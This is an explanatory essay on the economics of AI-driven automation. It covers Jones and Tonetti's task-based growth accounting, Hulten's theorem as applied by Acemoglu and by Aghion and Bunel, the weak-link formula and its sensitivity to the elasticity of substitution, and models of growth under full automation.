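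In a hypothetical economy, households buy food and haircuts in fixed proportions and at first spend half their money on each. Farm productivity grows 5 percent a year, while barbers never get faster. The economy initially grows about 2.5 percent a year. Fifty years later, food takes only 8 percent of spending and growth has fallen to 0.4 percent a year, even though farm productivity is still growing 5 percent a year.

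Real farming has followed the first part of this story. In Jones and Tonetti's data, TFP in American agriculture grew 3.3 percent a year from 1950 to 2021, or about tenfold. In private business as a whole, it grew 1.2 percent a year, which would multiply it by only 2.3 over the same period. Farming once employed most people in today's rich countries and now employs a few percent. As Syverson notes, workers moved first into manufacturing and then into services. Another tenfold improvement in farming would add much less to total income than the last one did.

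Computing is a more recent case. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Prices fell faster than use grew, as one would expect if σ is below 1.

A technology's share can also grow while firms are finding new uses for it, as happened in the late 1990s. These figures come from a 2024 release and miss most of the recent spending on AI data centres, which Syverson says was unmistakable in the investment statistics by 2025. So a higher share for computers in the next few years would not refute the longer pattern.

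In the barber example, growth faded because productivity improved in only one half of the economy. Growth in the United States did not fade this way, and the task model offers an explanation. Better machines reduce the share of income that goes to the tasks they already do, but firms also automate more tasks every year, which raises capital's share. If these effects roughly balance, capital's share stays about the same.

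### How much growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti used this model to divide past growth among its sources. Their calculation rests on two equations:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income · gap

growth of effective labour per worker = baseline growth + x / (1 − σ)

- Baseline growth combines people's improvement at the tasks they do with all other sources of TFP growth, such as better use of talent.
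- The gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.
- x is the automation rate, meaning the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year.

Government statistics provide everything except x, σ and the two unknowns, which are baseline growth and the gap. For private business, Jones and Tonetti put x at 1.7 percent a year and σ at 0.3. The crowding of workers into fewer tasks then accounts for 1.7 / 0.7, or 2.4 points of growth in effective labour. Effective labour grew 2.3 percent a year, so baseline growth comes out at −0.1 percent. With a capital share of 35 percent, machines must then have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people to produce TFP growth of 1.2 percent.

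People hardly improved in these figures, which already exclude the effect of more education. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today would be than a graduate in 1950 at writing an essay without a computer, and the answer is probably not much.

The 3.6 points are a minimum, assuming that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour as the average task people still do. Jones and Tonetti justify this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Work that people do slowly takes a lot of labour, so firms have more reason to automate it. The assumption is plausible, but nobody has tested it across the economy.

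In this model, the gain from automating a task builds up after the switch, because productivity in the task then grows at the machine's faster rate. The switch itself saves nothing, since a firm makes it when the machine's cost falls to the level of the worker's. If the machine's productivity grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than the worker's, a machine that only matches a worker today will do about twice as much as a worker in 20 years.

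Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines and people had improved at their historical rates but firms had automated no new tasks after 1950. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, compared with an actual 42 percent in 2023. Further improvements in the machines would then have made almost no difference. At least 87 percent of TFP growth in private business since 1950 would not have happened.

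| Sector | Automation frozen in | TFP growth (percent a year) | Gap, at least (points a year) | TFP growth lost, at least (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 87 |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 28 |
| Computers | 1987 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 57 |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 50 |
| Software | 1987 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 50 |

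Most of the individual sectors lose less because the freeze begins in 1987, which leaves losses less time to build up. In computers, baseline growth could be as high as 9 percent a year, so most of the progress may have come from sources other than automation.

The 87 percent measures how much of the growth that occurred depended on bringing machines into more tasks, not how poor Americans would be today if automation had stopped. If firms had been unable to automate anything new, inventors would presumably have worked harder on methods that make people more productive, and Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would have shifted.

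If it is roughly right, the record of steady 2 percent growth already includes a great deal of automation, and AI that only maintained the past rate of automation would leave growth about where it is. But with σ at 0.3, each percentage point added to the automation rate would raise the growth of effective labour by about 1.4 points. The historical argument for a small effect therefore depends on AI not automating work much faster than earlier machines did.

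### Dating automation with a chatbot

No statistical agency records when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead of hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry. They first asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks per sector, such as attaching tyres or managing the factory. People had to be able to do each task in principle, and the industry had to need it both in 1950 and today. They then asked what percentage of each task machines did, at ten-year intervals, and took a simple average.

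By this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. If the last figure is correct, people do 19 percent of the tasks but earn 58 percent of the income. This gap is hard to explain unless tasks are complements. If σ were 1 and all tasks were equally important, labour's share of income would equal its share of tasks.

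It is hard to say how accurate these percentages are, because they depend on what counts as one task and what it means for management to be 10 percent automated. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to estimate the margin of error, but the March draft doesn't include one. The published instructions for motor vehicles even include a request to consider what fraction of farms had automated a task, presumably because Jones and Tonetti adapted them from the agriculture version.

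The results for private business are sensitive to both σ and x.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, x halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth, at most (percent a year) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Gap, at least (points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost, at least (percent) | 57 | 87 | 134 | not reported |

A loss above 100 percent means that TFP would have fallen. Automation still accounts for more than half of TFP growth when σ is 0.1, so the conclusion holds for a wide range of values for σ. However, a large error in x would undermine it. If the true automation rate is half of the chatbot's estimate, the minimum gap shrinks to 0.1 points. Applied to 35 percent of income, that gap contributes less than 0.04 points a year to TFP growth, or about 3 percent of the total. The real gap could be above this minimum, but the data would no longer show that automation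 was important.

Such an error is plausible. If machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950, halving the automation rate since then would put their share in 2023 at about 64 percent instead of 81 percent. Two careful historians could easily differ by that much.

The headline figures have also changed between drafts. In slides from early January 2026, Jones and Tonetti reported a gap of at least 6.2 points and lost growth of 134 percent for private business. In a mid-January draft, they described the loss as essentially all of TFP growth and warned that the chatbot estimates were the main weakness in their results. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a seminar they gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

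The fall from 134 to 87 percent came from a different choice of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The January slides used 0.5, and the March draft gives the same results at that value. The automation rate was 1.7 percent both times. Jones and Tonetti now prefer 0.3 because a survey of published estimates puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about that level. Firms can respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour easier to substitute than the tasks themselves. The elasticity between tasks should therefore be no higher than the one between capital and labour. This reasoning is sensible, but the March draft is preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti say the numbers may change again.

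### New tasks for people

Every task on the chatbot's lists already existed in 1950, so the accounting leaves out work invented since, such as repairing computers. Jones and Tonetti treat most innovations as new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers have always had to till the soil, for example, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. They chose this approach partly because adding an essential task to their model could reduce output by creating another weak link.

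*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) gives new tasks a much larger role. In its model, inventors automate old tasks and create new ones in which labour has a comparative advantage, meaning that people do them better, relative to machines, than they do other work. Automation lowers employment and labour's share of income and may lower wages. New tasks have the opposite effects. In *Modeling Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that labour's share always falls when machines replace people in more tasks. New tasks can make up for this if they appear quickly enough.

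This gives a second explanation for why labour's share stayed fairly steady for so long. Jones and Tonetti attribute it to machines making their own tasks cheaper, while in Acemoglu and Restrepo's account people also kept finding new things to do. Both processes could have operated at once, but the second is less likely to continue when AI reaches human level.

New tasks went to people because earlier machines had very few abilities. A tractor could pull a plough, but it couldn't see a fault in cloth or learn to operate a telephone exchange. Computers could calculate, but for decades they couldn't follow an argument or calm an angry customer. Each time, people who lost work to a machine still had general abilities that the machine lacked, and new jobs used those abilities.

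Human-level AI would also have those general abilities for cognitive work. It could learn a newly invented office job as soon as a person could, so machines might do that job from the first day. The economy could keep creating new tasks without creating much new work for people. New physical tasks would still need people until robots could do them at a competitive cost.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a related objection to Jones and Tonetti, finding their accounting of the past very reasonable but doubting that it carries over to AI. Growth in their model is slow because it depends on human labour, which improves slowly. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment, and notes that companies have strong reasons to direct research at the tasks that hold up production. Coey admits that proposing such changes is much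 easier than building a model that includes them.

People might keep some new tasks even if machines could do them. As long as computing power is scarce, firms may reserve AI for the most valuable work and hire people for the rest, though they would have little reason to pay them more than a machine would cost. Customers may also prefer a person. Jones mentions art, music and sport, where much of the value comes from knowing that a human is performing.

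## Estimate the gain when AI does part of the work

Until machines can do everything, people will still do part of the economy's work. Economists have two rules for estimating how much AI can raise output in the meantime. Hulten's theorem applies when AI makes some tasks moderately cheaper. The weak-link formula covers the extreme case in which AI does some tasks without limit and at no cost. Both start from those tasks' share of total costs, but the results range from less than 1 percent more output to many times today's output.

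### Hulten's theorem

Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 5 percent of all costs in an economy, and a new tool makes it 20 percent cheaper. The economy saves 1 percent of its costs, so it can produce about 1 percent more with the same workers and machines. In general,

gain in TFP = share of costs affected × average cost saving

The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that this rule holds for small improvements in a competitive economy. The rule leaves out the gain from moving workers and machines between tasks afterward. That gain is almost zero for a small improvement, because in a competitive economy an hour of work is already worth about as much in one task as in another. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which measures how well one task makes up for another, also makes almost no difference when the change is small, so economists can use the rule without knowing it.

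Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used this theorem to estimate what AI would add to US productivity over ten years. The calculation multiplies four numbers:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

The 20 percent is the share of work that AI could affect. Eloundou and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to rate 19,265 tasks from a database of American occupations. Acemoglu kept only the tasks in which AI could do more than half of the activities, and weighted each occupation by its total wages.

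Firms won't use AI where it costs more than it saves. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that businesses could profitably automate 23 percent of the tasks suited to computer vision, the technology that recognises images. For lack of a better figure, Acemoglu applied this one to every kind of AI, which left tasks that account for 4.6 percent of GDP.

The 27 percent saving in labour costs is the average from two experiments. People who used ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40 percent faster, and customer service staff with an AI assistant worked 14 percent faster. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of costs in the industries concerned, so total costs in the affected tasks fall by 14.4 percent.

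The result is a 0.66 percent gain in TFP over ten years, or roughly 0.07 points a year. Acemoglu regards even this as an upper limit, because the experiments covered work in which success is easy to measure. Tasks such as diagnosing a patient or hiring a manager are harder for AI to learn. When Acemoglu assumed that such tasks make up 27 percent of the affected work and that AI saves only 7 percent of their labour costs, the ten-year gain fell to 0.53 percent.

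GDP should rise somewhat more than TFP, since higher productivity encourages firms to invest. Acemoglu put the gain in GDP at 0.93 to 1.16 percent over the decade. But people have to consume less to fund the extra investment, so living standards improve by less than GDP does.

Some of what AI adds to GDP could leave people worse off. In a study by Bursztyn and colleagues, students would have needed $53 a month on average to give up TikTok or Instagram, but would have paid $19 a month for everyone they knew to leave as well. Acemoglu used these figures in a very speculative calculation, in which manipulative uses of AI add 2 percent to GDP but make people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of their consumption.

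The calculation was not an estimate for human-level AI, and it leaves out scientific research, new tasks and new ways of organising work. In Project Syndicate, Acemoglu wrote that nobody can predict with any confidence what AI will do in 20 or 30 years, and that most effects over the next decade must come from existing technology and improvements to it. In April 2026 he was still doubtful about faster change and did not expect widespread automation within the next few years (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*).

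### Different inputs, ten times the gain

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same multiplication with other numbers and got a result about ten times as large.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could affect | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| Part of that work where AI is profitable | 23 percent | 50 percent |
| Saving in labour costs | 27 percent | 40 percent |
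| Labour's share of costs | 53.5 percent | 57 percent |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66 percent | 6.8 percent |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The estimates differ most in the share of work affected. Aghion and Bunel took their 60 percent from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require instead of at individual tasks. This test is looser because a job can depend on abilities that AI has even if AI can't do most of the work. Studies of individual tasks put the share at about 20 percent.

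Aghion and Bunel have a stronger case on profitability. The 23 percent reflects what computer vision cost at the time, and they point out that using that figure for a decade assumes AI never gets cheaper. If costs fall 22 percent a year, as computing costs had been, the profitable share reaches about 50 percent within ten years. Acemoglu answers that cheaper chips reduce only part of the cost, since firms also need data and programmers. If costs fell 10 percent a year instead, the share would rise to 30 percent and the ten-year gain to about 0.9 percent.

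To estimate the saving in labour costs, Aghion and Bunel added an experiment in which programmers finished a task 56 percent faster with an AI tool. They also used a later result for the customer service staff, whose gain grew from 14 to about 25 percent after a few months of practice.

Aghion and Bunel get between 0.07 and 1.24 points a year, using the lowest and highest values they consider plausible for each input. Filippucci, Gal and Schief of the OECD also started from Acemoglu's method and got 0.3 to 0.9 points, according to the abstract in himaginary's *奇跡か伝説か* (2025), a Japanese blog post. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth* (2025) quotes Goldman Sachs's forecast that AI could replace up to a quarter of current work, more than five times Acemoglu's 4.6 percent. The forecasters accept the theorem, and nearly all of their disagreement is about how much work AI will affect.

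### Which inputs are out of date

The experiments behind the 27 percent saving tested tools from 2023 or earlier on customer chats and on writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) examined 100,000 conversations with the company's AI model, Claude. It estimated that the tasks would have taken people about 90 minutes on average, and that Claude reduced this by about 80 percent.

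That figure is probably too high for work in general. Claude itself estimated the times, and people tend to bring it work that it does well. It also fails fairly often. For requests sent by customers' software, The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports success rates of roughly 60 percent on tasks under an hour and 45 percent on tasks over five hours. Allowing for failures roughly halved Anthropic's estimate of the boost to US labour productivity growth, from 1.8 percentage points a year, though newer models should fail less often.

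Even if AI saved 80 percent of the time on each task, with Acemoglu's other three inputs unchanged, TFP would rise only 2.0 percent over ten years, or 0.2 points a year. With Aghion and Bunel's values for those three inputs, the gain would be 13.7 percent, or about 1.3 points a year. How widely firms can use AI therefore affects the estimate more than how much time it saves on each task.

Acemoglu's evidence on adoption is also out of date. Fewer than 1.5 percent of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019, whereas 78 percent of firms used it in some form in the surveys that the economist Nick Bloom presented at Princeton (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a firm can use AI without investing in it. Acemoglu's warning that firms need time to adjust has held up better, since 91 percent of the respondents reported no effect on productivity over the previous three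 years.

The 20 percent share is harder to judge. It already allowed for software that people might later build on language models, but it gave no weight to tasks in which AI could do half of the activities or less. As AI systems learn to do longer pieces of work, more tasks will pass that threshold.

### The weak-link formula

The more generous inputs imply that AI cuts the cost of nearly a third of all work by almost half. For a change that large, σ matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti use a different rule to find the limit, asking what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same.

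To derive the answer, divide the tasks in their model into two groups. U is the output of the tasks that AI takes over, R is the output of the rest, and a and b are weights for how important each group is:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a · U^((σ−1)/σ) + b · R^((σ−1)/σ)

With σ below 1 the exponent is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero as U grows without limit. Total output then depends only on R:

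new Y = b^(σ/(σ−1)) · R

Nobody can observe b directly. But in a competitive economy, the remaining tasks' share of costs before the change is 1−s = b · (R/Y)^((σ−1)/σ), where s is the cost share of the tasks that AI takes over. Solving this for b and substituting gives

new Y / old Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table shows what output would be, as a multiple of its old level, in three cases.

| Tasks with unlimited productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
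|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2 percent) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (s = 1/3) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95 percent of all tasks | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Free and unlimited software would raise output by about 1 percent if σ is 0.3, and by 6 percent if it is 0.75. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns half of labour's two-thirds share of GDP. They round the gain from making cognitive work free and unlimited to 18 percent at σ = 0.3, but the formula gives 19. The US economy normally grows by 2 percent a year, which adds up to more than that in ten years.

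The last row treats the 95 percent as a share of costs. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people might still do for several decades: running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and looking after a confused patient with dementia at night. If σ is 0.3, unlimited productivity in everything else makes the economy 3.6 times as large, an increase that would take about 65 years at 2 percent growth. Growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks.

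These are all one-time gains in the level of output. If the 19 percent gain arrived over ten years, it would add about 1.8 points to annual growth during that decade and nothing after that.

The same model shows where Hulten's theorem stops being useful. Suppose AI raises productivity in tasks that account for a third of costs, and nothing else changes.

| Improvement in those tasks | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
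|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Twofold | 14 percent | 20 percent | 24 percent |
| Tenfold | 19 percent | 43 percent | 80 percent |
| Unlimited | 19 percent | 50 percent | 238 percent |

For a 3 percent improvement in productivity, Hulten's theorem gives the right answer whatever σ is. When productivity doubles, the gain clearly depends on σ. If σ is 0.3, a tenfold improvement captures nearly all of the possible gain, and making AI even better at the same tasks adds almost nothing.

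However, the formula keeps R fixed, which assumes that the analysts and programmers whose work AI takes over do no other work. If they moved to the remaining tasks with their equipment and were as productive there as anyone else, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1−s). At σ = 0.3, the gain from unlimited cognitive work would then be 78 percent instead of 19 percent, and the economy in the 95 percent case would be 72 times as large instead of 3.6 times.

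An accountant can't become an electrician overnight, and some accountants never will, so the 19 percent is closer to the short-run effect. The 78 percent is a ceiling for the long run at that value of σ. Jones and Tonetti present the formula as a warm-up exercise, and workers can move between tasks in their full model.

### How well do economists know σ?

Economists mostly infer σ from how easily firms replace labour with capital, which gives an upper limit on it. Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3, the mean in a survey by Gechert and colleagues, but also cite estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Young and 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval. Acemoglu uses 0.5, from a study by Humlum.

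This evidence makes 0.75 look too high but doesn't establish which value between 0.3 and 0.5 is right. Over that range, the gain from unlimited cognitive work goes from 19 to 50 percent. A later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper uses a σ of 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones. At that value the gain is 11 percent. Conversable Economist reports a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises 19 percent, which is what the formula gives for s = 1/2 and σ = 0.2.

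The estimates of σ come from ordinary differences in wages and equipment prices, but the formula applies them to a price of zero. The model assumes that σ is the same for every change, however large. For extreme changes, σ might be lower, because firms make the easy substitutions first, or higher, because a very low price makes it worth finding new uses.

Computers are the best test available because their price fell so far. Their share of income fell from 4.3 to 3.0 percent, which fits a σ below 1, but the drop is surprisingly small. Suppose computing became a hundred times cheaper relative to other goods over that period. If σ were 0.3 and computers had kept doing the same tasks, their share would have fallen to about 0.2 percent. The actual fall corresponds to a σ of about 0.9.

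The likely reason is that people kept finding new work for computers to do. Jones and Tonetti's model treats this as automating more tasks, with σ unchanged. A low σ is appropriate in the formula only for a fixed list of tasks, and over several decades the list gets longer.

Firms can also redesign their work to need less of whatever is scarce. If engineering analysis cost nothing, a manufacturer might simulate thousands of designs and build two prototypes where it used to build ten. The extra analysis would replace some physical work, and estimates based on how firms work now would miss this. Factory owners did something similar when they rearranged their buildings around electric motors, although this took decades.

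There are early signs of this with AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, told Fortune (2026) about "a small cohort of power users" who automate whole streams of work with AI agents. Most businesses still use AI minimally. Acemoglu cites research in which the gains from digital technology take at least 20 years to appear because firms have to reorganise first. Redesign is therefore a good reason to expect larger gains than the formula gives, but mainly in the long run.

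### What cost shares miss

Both rules use today's spending to estimate what AI could add, which can be misleading. Jones and Tonetti's 2 percent for software is based on the income of the publishing industry, which includes software companies. It leaves out most of the programs that banks and car makers write for themselves. More importantly, the 2 percent is the value of getting today's kind of software for free. Software that could do an accountant's job would also affect the accountant's pay, and s would be much larger.

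The one-third share for cognitive work is also an assumption, but the estimated gain is less sensitive to it. Raising the share to 40 percent increases the gain at σ = 0.3 from 19 to 24 percent.

Work that nobody buys because it is too expensive has no cost share. Few families can afford a private tutor for each child, so tutoring barely appears in GDP, yet good free tutoring could be worth a great deal to them. The same is true of a doctor available at any hour.

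Market power could reduce the gains. Both rules assume competition, but Aghion and Bunel warn that a few large companies control much of the data and computing power that AI needs. If those companies charge far more for AI than it costs them to run, other firms will use less of it.

### Why economists and AI optimists talk past each other

Coey contrasts AI executives, who expect very large effects within decades or even years, with economists whose models predict output 4 percent higher by 2040. That figure comes from the January draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper. Coey attributes most of the gap to weak links, which economists treat as a serious limit on growth. He also notes that a growth economist would have recognised every part of the model ten years ago.

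Coey thinks Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out several things that AI optimists care about. It has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task, so AI research that produces better AI researchers counts the same as any other research. Jones and Tonetti also estimate the model's parameters from more than 40 years of data, which gives little weight to what people have learned about AI in the past few years. If AI helps scientists choose better experiments and combine earlier findings, the returns to research could change.

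Coey also questions the assumption that either a machine or a person does each task. Many people now work with AI on the same task. If AI makes a nurse or an electrician faster at a task that slows everything else down, it strengthens a weak link without automating it. The objection is sensible because the model's slow growth comes from people hardly improving at the tasks they keep.

Jones and Tonetti's March draft partly addresses this criticism with a second scenario, in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In the scenario that continues the historical pattern, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend. Both scenarios have the same weak links, with σ at 0.3. The model can therefore produce rapid growth, but only if machines improve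 far faster across the economy than they have so far.

Jones argues that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the largest gains. In a February 2026 talk, Jones added that an effect can be very large even if it takes 30 years instead of five, and predicted that AI would change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Jones's view of the eventual effect is therefore closer to the optimists' view than the small estimates for 2040 suggest.

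The remaining disagreement is largely about dates. Bayesian Investor accepts the model but disputes its inputs. He predicts robots that can do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, while Jones's slower scenario implies the 2040s or later. He also expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest case Jones considers, and argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour. The claim about σ is too strong, because energy or land could still hold back an economy without workers, and σ would determine by how much.

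## Work out growth when machines can do all the work

The estimates so far assumed that people still do some of the economy's work, so output could not grow far beyond what those people produced. Full automation removes that limit because the workers are then machines, and the economy can build more of them.

In slides from 2026, Korinek divides economic history by which inputs to production people could reproduce. In the farming age, land was scarce, while labour was reproducible because more food led to more people. In the industrial age, capital became reproducible and labour became the scarce input. With human-level AI and robots, both capital and labour would be reproducible.

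### Machines that make machines

The simplest model of full automation is

Y = A · K

K is the stock of machines, which now includes robots and the computers that run AI. A is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines, a narrower meaning than in earlier formulas. Doubling K doubles output, whereas with a fixed human workforce it raised output by only 26 percent. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

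If people save and invest a share s of output, and a share δ of the machines wears out each year, then

growth rate = s · A − δ

The table assumes that people save 30 percent of output and that 5 percent of machines wear out each year.

| Yearly output per dollar of machines (A) | Growth (percent a year) | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 18 years |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7.3 years |
| 1 | 25 | 3.1 years |

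Growth continues in this model even if technology doesn't improve, because new machines never run short of workers. But growth is fast only if machines are cheap relative to what they produce.

In the United States, capital is worth about three years of output, so A is about one third today. If an automated economy had the same ratio and saved 21 percent of its output, as in the earlier example, it would grow 2 percent a year. Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee faster growth, because growth also depends on how much the machine workers cost and how much people invest.

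Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of 18 percent a year for a fully automated economy from an A of 0.5, a saving rate of 56 percent and wear of 10 percent. Latham-Proença (2026) calculates in *Catch-up growth after AI* that with 25 percent saving and 5 percent wear, the same growth would require an A of 0.92. Latham-Proença knows of no credible estimate of A for an economy of robots, data centres, power systems and mines.

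### How fast could industry copy itself?

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, approaches the problem through data on physical production. It starts with input-output tables, in which government statisticians record what each industry buys from every other. Combined with data on each industry's equipment, these tables make it possible to calculate how fast the economy could grow if it used all its output to expand.

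*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives a detailed calculation that divides the US economy into 398 industries. It assumes that robots and AI replace every worker but production methods otherwise stay the same, that a robot costs $30,000, and that AI needs about as much computation as a human brain. Each row of the table adds a cost to those in the rows above.

| Cost added | Doubling time, plants run as now | Doubling time, plants run around the clock |
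|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Harder mining, less fossil fuel | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

If robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computation, the 1.2 years in the second row would become 2.1.

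According to Binder, these rates are far above 2 percent a year mainly because an automated economy can reinvest much more of its output. People now consume about four-fifths of output, and most investment only replaces worn-out capital, since extra factories would have no workers. The automated economy would also make different things. Much of today's capital consists of homes, offices, shops and hospitals, which don't produce machines. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17 percent of output instead of 1 percent, and construction makes up 20 percent instead of 5 percent.

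Changing from one mix to the other takes time. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, energy production first doubles after about 4.3 years if the economy saves half its output and new capital takes six months to come into use. The second doubling takes another 2.3 years.

One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* expected advanced chip production to hold back growth because it is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital such an economy needs, but had not studied them in detail and acknowledged that the tables might hide the problem by including chips in a larger category. The objection therefore stands for the early years, when the economy would need many more chips than existing factories can make.

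Another reader asked who would buy all this output. Commenters suggested that an arms race could absorb any amount. That is true, but it would do little for living standards. Binder measures physical output and doesn't try to convert it into GDP, because prices would change so much.

Consumption could also grow more slowly than the stock of machines. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can reproduce themselves but consumer goods still require human work. Suppose the stock of machines grows 25 percent a year and capital's share in making consumer goods is one third. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 1 in that sector, consumption grows about 8 percent a year. If σ is below 1, consumption can grow only as fast as technology makes the human workers more productive.

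### Better machines and less saving

If A rises, growth speeds up. Suppose A starts at 0.5 and improves 2 percent a year, with saving and wear as in the first table. Growth is 10 percent at first and 25 percent after 35 years. Growth keeps rising after that, so it is explosive in the strict sense, although output remains finite at every date. Inventors would also have more reason to improve machines than they do today, because a shortage of workers would no longer limit what better machines can produce.

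The improvement might come partly from using the machines. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models firms that automate more tasks as they accumulate data. In the model, data or capital alone produces only limited growth, but each speeds up the accumulation of the other, and together they make output infinite in finite time. The result depends on treating all tasks as alike.

People might respond to rapid growth by saving less. With A at 0.5 and wear of 5 percent, growth would stop if saving fell to 10 percent of output. But the reward for saving also depends on A. In the standard model of saving, people choose a path on which consumption grows at

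(A − δ − ρ) / η

Here ρ measures impatience, and η measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to low consumption now and high consumption later. Korinek and Suh set ρ at 4 percent and η at 2, which gives growth of (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) / 2, or 18 percent. People choose faster growth as A rises. Trammell and Korinek show that if η is fixed, a fall in saving can't stop the acceleration. It could only if η rose quickly and without limit as people became richer.

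Saving is a greater concern before automation is complete. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that workers' savings pay for part of today's investment. If automation reduces labour income too early, it also reduces the money available for further automation. This danger ends at what they call breakaway, when savings from machine income alone can pay for maintaining and extending automation. The condition is theoretical, so we can't infer from it when a real economy would reach breakaway. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on capital income save a larger share of it than wage earners save of theirs, which would work against this fall in savings.

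### Why costly robots can eventually pay

Full automation can happen even if robots stay expensive, as long as wages rise enough. Suppose a machine can do everything a worker does but costs $5 million. If interest and wear come to 10 percent a year, the machine costs $500,000 a year to own, so no firm would use it to replace someone who earns $60,000. If wages rise 2 percent a year and the machine's price stays the same, the worker becomes more expensive after about 107 years. If the price also falls 5 percent a year, this takes about 30 years.

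Trammell and Korinek develop this argument from earlier work by Robin Hanson and others. Wages rise because machines become plentiful while workers don't, and high wages eventually make it profitable to manufacture workers too. They conclude that rapid growth is likely at some point, even if current data show no sign of it.

The argument holds only if such a machine is possible and its price doesn't rise with wages. A robot that takes a lot of human labor to build would become more expensive as wages rose, so the second condition may not hold until machines do most of the work of building robots.

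### Land, energy and materials

Even a fully automated economy can't manufacture more land. To include it, Trammell and Korinek use a version of the earlier production function:

Y = A · K^α · W^(1−α)

W is land, which also stands for other natural resources in fixed supply, and A is again technology in general. Machines now do all the work, so α is the share of income that goes to capital and labour together. In the long run, capital grows at the same rate as output. Growth then equals g_A + α · growth, where g_A is the rate at which technology improves, and solving this gives

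growth rate = g_A / (1 − α)

Before full automation, labour is the fixed input and α is about one third. If technology improves 1 percent a year, output per person grows 1.5 percent. With full automation and a land share of 5 percent, α is 0.95 and the same improvement produces growth of 20 percent a year. With a land share of 20 percent, growth would be 5 percent.

Land prevents growth from accelerating forever, but when its share is small, it has little effect on growth for a long time. With a 5 percent land share, doubling the number of machines still raises output by 93 percent. The economy approaches its long-run growth rate very slowly. If 30 percent of output is saved and 5 percent of machines wear out each year, growth in the stock of machines takes nearly 80 years to rise from 10 to 15 percent a year. For several decades, growth depends more on the cost of machines than on the long-run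 formula.

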